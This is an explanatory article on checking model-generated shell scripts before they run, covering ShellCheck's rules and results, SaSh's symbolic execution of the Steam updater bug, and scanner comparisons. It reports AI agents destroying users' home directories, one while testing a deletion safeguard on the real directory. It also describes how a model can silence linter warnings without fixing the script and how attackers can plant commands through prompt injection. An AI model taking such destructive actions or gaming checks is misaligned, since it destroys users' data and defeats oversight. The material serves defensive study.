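# Static analysis and symbolic execution of model-generated shell scripts before they run

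## Shell scripts written by language models, and what checking them in advance means

A shell is a program that reads and runs commands on Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems. A shell script is a text file of such commands. Language models now write many shell scripts. Some are for a person to run, and others are for an agent to run by itself. An agent is a program that lets a language model issue commands and read their output. The term *generated script* covers both kinds of script, as well as single commands written by a model.

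Static analysis means examining a program without running it. For a generated script, the aim is to determine what the script would do to the files on a machine before it runs. The techniques range from linters, which report suspicious patterns in a program's text, to symbolic execution, which simulates the script with unknowns in place of concrete inputs. Researchers have tried most of these techniques on scripts written by people or on single commands issued by agents. The shell treats a script the same way whoever wrote it, so the techniques also apply to whole generated scripts, but their success rates may differ because models may not make the same mistakes as people.

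In *Bad news*, a thread about his own machine, Guillemot (2026) describes an incident from August 2026 that shows the damage such scripts can do. Agents kept filling his disk with junk in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, so he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to build a mechanism that would give each agent a disposable part of `/tmp`. During a review he had not asked for, a safety classifier twice moved the work to another model, ending at Claude Opus 4.8. That model noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp`, which is a pointer to another location, could cause a deletion outside the directory. It wrote a "safe" delete script that was meant to remove things only from `/tmp`. To prove that the script worked, the model ran it on Guillemot's home directory, and the script deleted the directory.

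Guillemot's thread says only that the safeguard did not work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives a more specific cause. By that account the safeguard correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, and the cleanup step after the test then deleted it, because the test and the cleanup used the same variable name. These are slightly different stories: in the second one the guard did its job and an unguarded line next to it did the harm. An invented script of four lines reproduces that fault:

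```
target=$(mktemp -d)      # make a scratch directory for the test
target="$HOME"           # now the test: this should be refused
safe_delete "$target"    # refuses, correctly
rm -rf "$target"         # cleanup, meant for the scratch directory
```

The command `rm` deletes files. The `-r` option makes it also delete directories and everything in them, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. Each line of the script looks ordinary by itself, but `target` holds the wrong value by the time the last line runs. Finding the fault requires following that value through the script. Guillemot recovered most of his data from copies in version control, session logs and other places.

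Earlier that month, Claude Opus 5 deleted everything in a Reddit user's profile folder while making a backup, according to the user's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The model was working in a Unix-style shell on Windows, mistook the folder for a misplaced copy, and ran `rm -rf` on it.

A user may never see a shell command written by a language model before it runs. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic chose to make auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions, the default for new sessions of its coding agent on most plans from 14 August 2026.

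### How a shell runs a line

Under the standard that defines the shell language (The Open Group, 2024), the shell works in a cycle. It reads text, splits it into words and operators, and parses these into commands. It then performs word expansion, which replaces variables, wildcards and embedded commands with their final text. Finally, it passes the resulting arguments to a function, a built-in command such as `cd`, or an external program such as `rm`. When that finishes, the shell can collect an exit status, a number that indicates success or failure.

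The shell expands words in a fixed order. It first replaces a leading tilde with the home directory, variables with their values, embedded commands with their output and arithmetic with its result. It then performs field splitting, which cuts unquoted results into separate arguments, normally at spaces, tabs and newlines. Next it replaces wildcards with the names of matching files, and finally it strips the quotation marks.

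Take the command `rm -rf "$WORK"/*`, where the script's author means `WORK` to hold the name of a scratch directory.

| Value of `WORK` | After the variable is replaced | Arguments that `rm` receives |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/job`, holding two files | `/tmp/job/*` | `-rf`, `/tmp/job/a.log`, `/tmp/job/b.log` |
| empty | `/*` | `-rf`, `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/usr` and every other visible entry at the root of the disk |

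In both cases `rm` receives a finished list with no trace of `$WORK`, so it cannot tell an intended deletion from an accident. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes a 2015 bug of this kind in the updater for Valve's game client Steam. The quotation marks prevent field splitting but do not protect against an empty variable. An empty variable would have been harmless in `rm -rf $WORK`, without the slash and star, because under the standard the shell drops an unquoted argument that comes out empty, and `rm` would have received no file to delete.

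Sometimes a single character causes the dangerous expansion. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a session that deleted most of a user's Mac, which traced the deletion to the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments are project folders, but the shell expands the `~` in the fourth to the path of the user's home directory, so the command deletes everything in it.

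### Why the shell is hard to check

Nearly everything in a shell is text. A variable holds a string, which after word expansion may serve as a file name, an option, several arguments or the name of the program to run. Many other languages attach types to values, so a tool can tell a number from a list before the program starts. Shell commands pass raw bytes to one another. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason why shell script checkers still rely mostly on surface patterns.

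Separate programs also do most of a shell script's work. A line such as `git clean -fd` starts one of these programs, and the shell language does not define what it does to the disk. An analyser can follow the script's branches and assignments exactly, but it needs a description of each outside command to determine that command's effects. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell driven by a language model, treats the code that ties commands together as fully analysable and handles the use of outside commands as a separate problem.

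Then there is the matter of failure. In most programming languages an unhandled error halts the program. A shell by default records the failed command's exit status and goes on to the next line. Consider:

```
cd "$WORK"
rm -rf *
```

If the directory in `WORK` does not exist, `cd` fails, the shell stays in the user's current directory, and the second line empties that directory. Script authors can set an option that stops the script at many such failures, but by default it continues. The shell also does not check the whole script before starting. Under the standard, it executes each complete command before parsing the next, so a syntax error near the end of a script does not prevent the deletions above it.

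Finally, `rm` has no undo and does not move files to a recycle bin. A spreadsheet script that produces a wrong total can be corrected and run again, but not if it has deleted its own input. Lazarek and colleagues observe that most real shell bugs are normal executions by the shell's own rules. The shell therefore reports no error, so an analyser needs a separate definition of what counts as damage.

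### What an analysis can promise

Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, describe their subject as reasoning about the behaviour of programs without running them. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes the real values of its variables and the real effects of its commands, but only for that run, and a script that deletes files needs a disposable environment to run in. A static tool can in principle cover every run, including the one in which `WORK` is empty, but it has to guess or approximate much of what a real run would reveal.

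Because these checks rely on approximation, they can flag a harmless script (a false positive) or fail to flag a dangerous one (a miss). The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that a check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, particularly when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and a check has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. The check catches 9 of the 10 dangerous commands but also raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly five in six alarms are wrong. A user who sees such alarms all day will soon approve the flagged commands without reading them.

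An analysis is *sound* for a given kind of danger if, whenever it passes a script, no run of that script does the dangerous thing, on any input or in any environment. A tool that flags every script is sound but useless. It is hard to be sound and still pass most harmless scripts, and the shell makes this harder than usual because almost any script is dangerous in some environment. For example, `rm -rf "$1"` deletes whatever the caller names, which could be the home directory. Lazarek and colleagues argue that counting such cases would mean warning about the vast majority of practical `rm` commands, and their analyser, SaSh, deliberately looks for faults that appear even under favourable conditions.

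That tradeoff is reasonable for a tool that warns a careful developer, but less so when an agent runs the script, because the model that wrote `$1` also supplies its value.

Could a clever enough analyser avoid both sorts of error? It could not, and the reason is mathematical. Suppose that somebody builds a program called `checker` that examines any script and always decides correctly, in finite time, whether running it would delete the home directory. Let `checker` exit with success when its verdict is "harmless". Now write this script, in which `$0` stands for the script's own file:

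```
if checker "$0"; then rm -rf "$HOME"; fi
```

This script deletes the home directory if `checker` calls it harmless and does nothing if `checker` calls it dangerous. The verdict is wrong either way, so no such `checker` can exist. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result from deletions to every non-trivial question about what programs do, meaning any question whose answer is not the same for all programs. Any analyser must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a real problem, or fail to reach a verdict.

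The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible script, but it allows one that is right about nearly all the scripts that people and models actually write. Many dangerous commands, such as `rm -rf ~`, are easy to recognise. How close a tool comes to that accuracy in practice has to be measured.

### Symbolic execution in four lines

The idea of symbolic execution dates from the 1970s, but Bailey and Nicholas (2025) explain in *Symbolic Execution in Practice* that it became practical only with modern solvers. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all be true at once and, if so, can supply values that satisfy them. Their example is a function that doubles its input `x` and does something interesting if the result is 12. The engine passes the solver the constraint 2*x* = 12 and gets back *x* = 6, without having to try one number after another.

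The same procedure works on a shell script. This toy script is meant to delete a named folder inside `/tmp`; `$1` is the first argument the user supplies.

```
dir="$HOME"
if [ "$1" != "" ]; then dir="/tmp/$1"; fi
rm -rf "$dir"
echo "Removed $dir"
```

A developer who tests it with the argument `job7` will see `/tmp/job7` disappear and conclude that all is well. A symbolic execution engine does not choose an argument. It writes *x* for the unknown text of `$1` and carries *x* along. At the second line the outcome depends on *x*, so the engine follows both branches and notes what must be true for each. One sequence of branches through a program is an execution path, and the constraints under which the program takes it are its path condition. This script has two execution paths:

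| Execution path | Path condition | Value of `dir` at the `rm` line |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies an argument | *x* ≠ "" | `/tmp/` followed by *x* |
| The user supplies none | *x* = "" | the home directory |

The analyser also needs a list of protected locations, which are file paths that must not be deleted. Suppose the list contains the home directory, `/home/ana`. At the `rm` line, the analyser uses the solver to check, for each execution path, whether the path condition can hold while `dir` equals `/home/ana`. It can on the execution path without an argument, and the solver's answer shows that running the script with no argument would delete the home directory. On the other execution path, `dir` is `/tmp/` followed by some text *x*, which can't equal `/home/ana` because the second characters differ. The solver reports a contradiction, and the analyser raises no alarm for that path.

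That second verdict is wrong. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one level", so a user who passes `../home/ana` makes `dir` equal to `/tmp/../home/ana`, which is the same directory as `/home/ana`. The solver correctly answered a question about strings, but the question should have been about locations on disk. An analysis depends on how well it models the world outside the script, and this one missed the case because its model was too crude.

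The other worry is scale, because each branch on an unknown value can double the number of execution paths. Bailey and Nicholas note that *n* branches can give up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> paths.

### Bugs, unwanted commands and planted ones

A deletion can be dangerous for different reasons, and a method that handles one well may fail on another. Anthropic's threat model for Claude Code's auto mode separates an agent's honest mistakes from what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Attacks are a third source of danger.

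An honest bug is a script that does something its writer did not mean. Both August deletions were honest bugs. So was a pattern in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that Thibault Sottiaux described in a July 2026 statement, reproduced in Willison (2026). GPT-5.6 would try to redefine the variable `HOME` to point at a temporary directory, and then delete the real home directory by mistake. Static analysis is most likely to catch bugs of this sort, because detecting the damage doesn't require knowing what the user asked for. Hardly anyone wants to lose a home directory, so a list of protected locations can stand in for the user's wishes. Checking against the list can still miss some deletions, because the text of a file path may not show where it leads. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an accident in September 2026 in which an agent's cleanup followed Windows folder links into a developer's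 live files.

A script can also work exactly as written and still do something the user did not want. For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete a folder of old experimental results. The variable is set, the folder exists, the command succeeds, and no protected location is involved. Whether the deletion was acceptable depends on the preceding conversation, which is not in the script. Static analysis can still report that the script will delete the folder, but a person, or another model that has read the request, has to judge whether the user asked for that.

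The remaining danger is a command planted by an attacker. Agents read web pages, documentation and other people's code, where an attacker can hide instructions in the hope that the model will follow them. This is called prompt injection, and Anthropic has a separate defence against it, a probe that screens what an agent's tools return. Attackers, unlike accidental bugs, can adapt to static analysis. A check that detects 95% of accidental bugs may do far worse against an attacker who has studied it and chooses commands it misses. The harmful code may not even need to be in the script. A line such as `curl "$URL" | sh` downloads another script and runs it immediately, so an analyser that runs beforehand can examine only that line, not the script it downloads.

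## Checking a script's text against known bad patterns

Many shell mistakes recur in much the same form. A linter contains a list of patterns for such mistakes and reports every place where a script matches one. The usual linter for shell scripts is ShellCheck, which Vidar Holen maintains. More than 60% of popular shell projects on GitHub use it, according to Lazarek and colleagues.

A linter first parses the script, meaning that it works out the grammatical structure without running anything. The result is a syntax tree. For the command `rm -rf "$WORK"/*`, the tree looks roughly like this:

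```
command
  name: rm
  argument: -rf
  argument:
    inside quotation marks: the variable WORK
    outside quotation marks: /*
```

The linter then checks each part of the tree against its rules. One rule might look for an `rm` command with an argument in which a slash directly follows a variable. Matching against the tree is more precise than searching the text. A text search would flag the line `echo 'rm -rf "$WORK"/*'`, which only prints such a command. In the tree, the quoted text is a single string argument to `echo`, so the rule doesn't match.

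For each match, ShellCheck gives the line and column, a rule number, a short message and a severity level (error, warning, info or style). According to its manual, it mainly targets beginner and intermediate mistakes. ShellCheck also uses dataflow analysis to track some values from where a script sets them to where it uses them, but most of its rules concern the form of the code.

### Two rules and their repairs

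ShellCheck's rule SC2086 covers unquoted variables. Suppose `dir` holds `/home/ana/old files` and a script runs `rm -rf $dir`. The shell splits the value at the space, so `rm` receives two arguments, `/home/ana/old` and `files`. If Ana also has a folder called `old`, the script deletes it and leaves the folder she meant to delete. The shell also expands any wildcards in the unquoted value. The fix given in *SC2086* is to write `rm -rf "$dir"`, which passes the value as a single argument.

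Sometimes a script needs the splitting. If `options` holds `-j 5 -B`, then `make $options file` passes `-j`, `5` and `-B` as separate arguments, and quotation marks would turn them into one meaningless argument. The page recommends storing such options in an array, a variable that holds a list. ShellCheck drops the warning when its analysis indicates that a variable contains no spaces or special characters. That analysis can be wrong, so an optional check warns about missing quotation marks even then.

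The command `rm -rf "$WORK"/*` satisfies SC2086 but is still dangerous when `WORK` is empty. Rule SC2115 covers this case, and the example in ShellCheck's *SC2115* comes from the Steam updater:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*         # flagged
rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*     # suggested repair
```

The characters `:?` make the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty or unset. The shell checks this during word expansion, so the script aborts before `rm` starts. According to the page, if the value comes from an embedded command, the script should first assign the output to a variable and then apply `:?` to that variable, because even a simple command can fail and return nothing.

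The `:?` repair rejects only empty and unset variables. If `STEAMROOT` holds `/home`, the shell still runs the command. In the four-line script that reproduced the August accident, `target` held the home directory, so `:?` would have changed nothing. Neither rule would have flagged that script, because it quotes `$target` and no slash follows.

A separate ShellCheck rule warns about variables that a script uses but never assigns. By default it covers only names with lowercase letters, because scripts conventionally use all-capital names for values that come from outside. A script that uses `WORK` without assigning it therefore gets no warning unless the user turns on an optional check. ShellCheck also does not track assignments that happen only at run time, such as those made with `eval`, a command that runs text as code.

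### How many real bugs ShellCheck finds

Lazarek and colleagues tested ShellCheck 0.11.0 on 61 real shell programs with 116 documented bugs, collected from forums, bug trackers and code repositories. People wrote most of these programs. Six come from incidents with Claude, but the paper gives no separate ShellCheck results for those six.

ShellCheck gave a related warning for 42 of the 116 bugs, a detection rate of 36%. This count is generous because it includes any warning connected with a bug, even one that did not describe it. For instance, a condition in Ubuntu's backup manager always has the same outcome. ShellCheck did not report this, but the researchers counted the bug as detected because ShellCheck advised against using `$?` in that condition. Although the researchers turned on all optional checks, they may have lowered the detection rate by asking only for findings at the info level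 or above, which leaves out the style suggestions that ShellCheck reports by default.

The 42 hits are also unevenly spread. Eighteen come from one MongoDB backup script whose developers marked comments with `//`, as in C, instead of `#`. Without that script, the count is 24 of 98, or about a quarter.

The researchers then rewrote the programs containing those 42 bugs so that they looked different but did the same thing. In the MongoDB script, they stored `//` in a variable `c` and replaced each `//` with `$c`. ShellCheck found none of the bugs in the rewritten programs, while SaSh, the researchers' own symbolic execution engine, found all of them.

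When run on corrected versions of the programs, ShellCheck stopped giving the original warning for 35 of the 42 bugs and kept giving it for the other 7. It gave no relevant warning for the remaining 74 bugs before or after the correction.

The Steam updater shows both kinds of error. The script finds its own directory with `cd` and stores the result in `STEAMROOT`. If a user starts it from inside that directory, the `cd` can fail and leave the variable empty.

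| Version of the script | Deletion line | Effect if `cd` fails | ShellCheck 0.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | deletes everything the user can write to | warns |
| Slash moved into the assignment of `STEAMROOT` | `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*` | the same | no warning |
| Original line inside `if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]` | `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | deletes nothing | warns |

SC2115 matches a variable followed by a slash in an argument of `rm`. In the second version, the slash is part of the variable's value, so the rule finds no match even though the command is still dangerous. Even `:?` would not help there, because a variable that holds `/` is not empty. In the third version, the pattern is still present, but the shell reaches that line only when the variable has a value. Handling all three cases correctly requires working out what `STEAMROOT` can contain when the shell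 reaches the `rm` command, which SC2115 does not do.

The researchers wrote the variants to demonstrate ShellCheck's weakness, so the result of zero out of 42 is not an estimate of how many ordinary scripts escape it. Nobody stores comment marks in a variable by accident, but putting the slash in the assignment is a natural way to write the script. An attacker can also keep rewording a planted command until the warning disappears.

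The false alarm in the third version matters less than it may seem to. ShellCheck's page for SC2115 lists no exceptions, which is defensible because adding `:?` inside a working guard takes a few characters and protects the line if someone later removes the guard. A model can make this change at once, though a person may resent the extra work.

In 2015 ShellCheck had no rule for the Steam pattern. Its developers added one only after the Steam incident, and they added another after an Nvidia driver installer deleted `/usr`. A list that grows this way covers mistakes people have already made and reported, but models may make others.

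### Linters on scripts that models wrote

Few researchers have run a linter on model-written shell code. The most direct measurements come from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*. They gave models 773 tasks that call for a single line of Bash, the most common Unix shell, and 179 that call for a longer script. They then checked whether the result parsed, whether ShellCheck reported anything, and whether it passed functional tests. These are some of their results for the longer scripts:

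| Model | Scripts that parse | Parsed scripts with a ShellCheck finding | Scripts that pass the functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 40% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 36% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98% | 66% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95% | 87% | 91% |
| BashCoder-R1 | 95% | 16% | 94% |

Single lines had fewer findings, 31% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 52% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better.

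Findings here range from errors to informational remarks. The paper's examples include a variable left unquoted in two places and a `read` command without the option that preserves backslashes. Because the paper doesn't break down findings by rule, its figures don't give a rate for dangerous deletions.

By the paper's percentages, 74 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 179 scripts either failed to parse or had at least one finding, and 62 of those 74 passed the functional tests. Most findings may be trivial, but the tests could also have missed real faults because they ran in fresh temporary directories with files prepared for the purpose. Missing quotation marks do no harm there unless a file name contains a space.

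BashCoder-R1 is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after further training, in which half of the reward in the last stage depended on ShellCheck finding nothing. The share of its scripts with findings fell from 87% to 16%, while the share that passed the functional tests rose slightly, so the model did not reduce findings by writing useless scripts. However, Yu and colleagues measured the improvement with the same tool that supplied the reward, and they acknowledge that ShellCheck can't detect some failures, such as those that appear only in a particular environment. Given ShellCheck's results on documented bugs, a model could learn to write scripts that pass ShellCheck without making their deletions correspondingly safer.

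*Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for model-generated scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell language. Microsoft's linter could parse 90% of the scripts, and more than a quarter drew warnings. The models were specialised in writing attack code, so this is weak evidence about everyday scripts.

### Pattern rules on agent skills

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for the agent software OpenClaw. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills in a May 2026 snapshot of the registry. The first applied static rules to each skill's text and code. The second, VirusTotal, combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector,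 uses a language model to judge what a skill's instructions and permissions could lead to.

The static rules flagged 4,434 skills, or 6.6%. The rule for destructive deletion commands matched 201 skills, about 0.3% of the total. Nobody has checked by hand how many of these would delete anything of value, and some are presumably ordinary cleanup.

The scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, only one scanner flagged 81.9%, and all three flagged 468. No two scanners overlapped on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. This is partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the others. It flagged 32,856, so its overlap with the static rules could not have exceeded about 13% even if it had flagged every skill that they did. VirusTotal and the static rules are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225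 and 4,434. They had only 586 in common, an overlap of 6.5%.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they inspect different things, and the results for malicious skills fit this explanation. The registry's automated review, which relied almost entirely on GPT-5.5, judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, and the static rules flagged 26. Without human labels, these counts are not true detection rates, but they give little support for letting text rules alone decide what an agent may install.

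### Feeding the warnings back to the model

Linters are still worth running on generated scripts. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that static analysers are faster and use fewer resources than tools that run the code or prove it correct. ShellCheck also needs no test environment. Each of its warnings identifies a line and a rule, with a page that explains the danger and usually how to fix it. ShellCheck can also output its findings in a machine-readable format and generate some fixes automatically.

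A repair loop is simple to build. The model writes a script, the linter checks it, and the model receives the warnings and tries again. *SLMFix* (2025) uses such a prompt for Bash, containing the user's request, the command and a list of its syntax errors. To prepare their training data, Yu and colleagues used a loop with up to three attempts and discarded whatever still failed. Neither paper shows how often a loop removes a dangerous deletion command, and *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* treats as an open question whether static analysis alerts can guide a model as well as compiler errors do.

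A checker can also keep a model from changing code that needs no repair. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which is not about shell scripts, agents were told to review and fix five code changes that were already correct. Without a checker, they made unnecessary edits or removed the feature altogether in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. When a rule checker reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Relying on ShellCheck in the same way would be risky for shell scripts, because it gave no relevant warning for 74 of the 116 documented bugs.

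A model can also silence a warning without fixing the script. The comment `# shellcheck disable=SC2115` turns off the rule for the command below it, and a `.shellcheckrc` file in the same directory or any directory above can turn it off for the whole script. A repair loop should therefore remove such comments before each check and run ShellCheck with the `--norc` option, which ignores configuration files. Moving the slash also silences the warning, and neither measure prevents this. ShellCheck then accepts a script that can still empty the disk.

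## Symbolic execution of a shell script, step by step

ShellCheck misses the Steam bug once the slash moves because it doesn't determine what `STEAMROOT` contains. SaSh, the symbolic execution engine that Lazarek and colleagues built, does so, at least roughly. Narsipur's *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* describes Shseer, the earlier engine that SaSh grew out of, as a bug finder and not a verification tool. The same is true of SaSh, so a warning indicates a probable fault, but a script that produces no warnings may still be unsafe.

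### What the engine keeps track of

SaSh parses the script into a syntax tree, as a linter does. It then walks the tree in the order a shell would run the commands, updating a record called the symbolic state. Each state describes a point on one execution path, for all the inputs and environments that could lead there. SaSh starts with a single state and holds several once the script branches.

Each state has nine parts. The path condition lists what must be true for the script to have taken this execution path. The assertions are statements that should hold if the script is free of bugs, such as "this command deletes no protected location". A model of the file system maps each file path the script has touched to a file, a directory or a deletion. One table holds the global variables, another holds the running function's variables, and a third links function names to their code. The state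 also holds the exit status of the last command, a flag for whether this execution path has ended, and the shell options in force.

The shell options SaSh handles include `set -e`, which stops a script at most failed commands, and `set -u`, which stops it at an unset variable. The Steam updater would have been harmless under `set -e`, because the shell would have stopped at the line that failed to find the directory.

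SaSh marks the exit status as either derived or assumed. Suppose a script runs `mkdir out` and then tests whether the command succeeded. SaSh normally assumes that it did. Without the mark, the test would appear to have only one possible result, and SaSh would report a pointless condition in a sensible script.

At the start, standard variables such as `HOME` and `PWD` (the current directory) hold symbols. A symbol stands for the same unknown text throughout, so `$HOME` on the first line equals `$HOME` on the last. A variable that the script never sets also gets a symbol when it first appears, since the caller's environment might define it.

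### The Steam updater, line by line

These two lines contain the bug. In the real updater, 342 other lines separate them, so SaSh also has to choose which execution paths to follow first.

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The variable `$0` holds the name under which the user started the script, and `${0%/*}` cuts off the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/update.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. The `cd` command changes to that directory, `echo` prints its path, and `STEAMROOT` receives `/opt/steam`, as Valve's developers intended.

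Now suppose a user inside that directory types `sh update.sh`. The name has no slash, so `${0%/*}` gives `update.sh`, and `cd` fails because that is a file. Because `&&` runs its second command only if the first succeeds, the shell skips `echo`, `STEAMROOT` is left empty, and the last line becomes `rm -rf /*`. Typing `./update.sh` would have been fine, because `${0%/*}` would have given `.`, the current directory.

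SaSh writes *x* for the value that `STEAMROOT` will receive, rather than trying out these names, and interprets the embedded command to find *x*. It replaces `${0%/*}` with a fresh unknown, *d*, instead of computing it. The command after `&&` runs only if `cd` succeeds, so the engine forks the state there. Below, *w* is the working directory after a successful `cd`.

| What the engine does | Path condition if `cd` succeeds | Path condition if `cd` fails |
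|---|---|---|
| Begins the assignment | none | none |
| Replaces `${0%/*}` with *d* | none | none |
| Interprets `cd` and forks at `&&` | status of `cd` = 0 | status of `cd` ≠ 0 |
| Runs or skips `echo $PWD` | unchanged; the output is *w* | unchanged; there is no output |
| Gives `STEAMROOT` its value | status of `cd` = 0 and *x* = *w* | status of `cd` ≠ 0 and *x* = "" |
| Applies the effect of `rm` | the same, and *x*`/*` no longer exists | the same, and `/*` no longer exists |

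On the branch where `cd` succeeds, SaSh also records an assertion that *d* must be a directory, for the solver to check later.

At the last line, SaSh looks up the command specification for `rm -rf`, which defines the command as deleting everything its arguments name. The engine adds the deletion to the path condition and to its file-system model. It also creates an assertion that none of the deleted files is a protected location, which the paper calls a critical path.

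The solver then checks both execution paths. If `cd` succeeded, *x* could be `/opt/steam`, which makes the assertion true, so SaSh raises no alarm. If `cd` failed, the path condition can hold, but the assertion is then always false because `/*` covers protected locations. SaSh therefore reports "Deletion of /* due to empty $STEAMROOT" and gives the line number.

That message does not show that typing `sh update.sh` triggers the deletion. SaSh lost this information when it replaced `${0%/*}` with an unknown unrelated to `$0`. Shseer makes the same simplification, and Narsipur defends it, arguing that constraints about parts of strings are hard for a solver and would add little to the analysis. He is right when the goal is to find the bug, but a developer who wants to reproduce it must work out the dangerous command by hand.

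### Why the warning disappears after the repair

The repaired updater deletes only if the variable has a value:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
  rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi
```

The first line again leaves two states. The `if` splits each of them, which gives four combinations:

| `cd` | Test for a value | Path condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
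| succeeds | passes | status of `cd` = 0, *x* = *w*, *x* ≠ "" | `rm` deletes *x*`/*`, which can avoid every protected location |
| succeeds | fails | status of `cd` = 0, *x* = *w*, *x* = "" | the script skips `rm` |
| fails | passes | status of `cd` ≠ 0, *x* = "", *x* ≠ "" | contradiction: no run can do this |
| fails | fails | status of `cd` ≠ 0, *x* = "" | the script skips `rm` |

Only in the third row would `rm` receive `/*`. That row's path condition requires *x* to be both empty and not empty, so the solver rejects it and SaSh gives no warning.

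The analysis also catches the bug when the assignment adds the slash. The failed branch then ends with *x* = "/", and `rm` receives *x* followed by `*`, which is again `/*`.

### When SaSh issues a warning

For each assertion *A* on each execution path, SaSh checks whether the path condition *P* is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true, and whether *P* ∧ *A* (both together) is satisfiable. It warns when *P* is satisfiable and *P* ∧ *A* is not. In the third row of the last table, *P* ∧ *A* is unsatisfiable because *P* is, so an engine that checked only *P* ∧ *A* would raise a false alarm.

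The analyser in the earlier four-line example warned if `dir` *could* equal the home directory, that is, if *P* ∧ ¬*A* was satisfiable. SaSh uses a less strict test and warns only if the deletion *cannot avoid* a protected location. For `rm -rf "$1"`, the stricter test gives a warning because the argument could be `/home`, but SaSh does not because the argument could also be `/tmp/job`.

In the Steam updater, the deletion is certain whenever `cd` fails. Whether `cd` fails depends on how the user starts the script, and someone who always types the full file path will never lose a file. The deletion is therefore certain on one execution path but only possible for the script as a whole. This is consistent with the first figure in the 2025 paper by Lazarek and colleagues, in which SaSh analyses a script ending in `rm "$V"/*` and reports that the root directory "may" be deleted. In the same paper,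 they attach the Steam warning to one of two execution paths.

The figure omits the lines before `rm "$V"/*`. The deletion warning follows from the rule only if one of those lines leaves `V` empty on at least one execution path. If `V` were unknown, it could hold `/tmp/job`, and the assertion could be true.

An assertion can also be about what might happen. SaSh warns about `rm -rf /usr/$1` because the unquoted `$1` might contain a space, although most values will not. The assertion here is that the text cannot be split dangerously, and an unquoted unknown value is enough to make it false.

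Another case is harder to reconcile with the rule. In a script for a computing cluster, `xargs` runs `mv` repeatedly with the same destination. If the destination is an existing directory, `mv` puts all the files inside it. Otherwise, each file overwrites the one before. SaSh warns that data will be lost unless the destination is already a directory. Under the stated rule, it should give no warning, because the destination may well be a directory, in which case the assertion holds. Lazarek and colleagues do not explain how the check handles this condition. SaSh probably examines the case without a directory separately, much as it would a branch, and prints that condition with the warning.

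The lenient rule leaves a gap in the repaired updater. According to Lazarek and colleagues, the repaired `rm` line can never delete from the root in any environment, but this is slightly too strong. Suppose that the script lies in the root directory itself and a user in `/opt` starts it as `../update.sh`. Then `cd ..` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` holds `/`, the test for a value passes, and `rm` deletes everything. SaSh says nothing because *x* could also be `/opt/steam`. The 2025 paper has a repair that does stop this case:

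```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then
```

The command `realpath` gives the actual location behind a file path, so the test rejects both an empty variable and one that holds `/`. SaSh may have more trouble with this safer version, because the engine replaces a command's output with an unconstrained unknown when it has no description of that output. Unless SaSh has a description for `realpath`, the solver can find a value that lets the failed branch pass the test, and SaSh issues the warning again.

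Shseer can start from the machine's actual environment instead of unknown values, which would suit an agent about to run a generated script. If the analysis also has the real argument, it can determine whether `rm -rf "$1"` targets a protected location, so there is less uncertainty for the lenient rule to cover.

### Branches, loops, subshells and functions

SaSh follows both outcomes of `if`, `&&`, `||` and `!`, and adds the matching constraint to each path condition. It then merges the resulting states if they agree on everything it models. Shseer can also merge states that differ. For example, suppose an `if` sets `x` to 10 when two arguments are equal and to 20 otherwise. SaSh would keep two states afterward, while Shseer keeps one, in which the value of `x` depends on the comparison.

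The `case` command, which compares a text with a list of patterns, gets weaker treatment. SaSh explores its branches but does not record which pattern matched, because its constraint language cannot express shell patterns. This could cause false alarms. Consider another way to repair the updater:

```
case "$STEAMROOT" in "") exit 1 ;; esac
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The script exits if `STEAMROOT` is empty, so the variable must have a value on the branch where the pattern doesn't match. If SaSh follows that branch without recording this, it reaches `rm` with an empty `STEAMROOT` and warns about a correct script.

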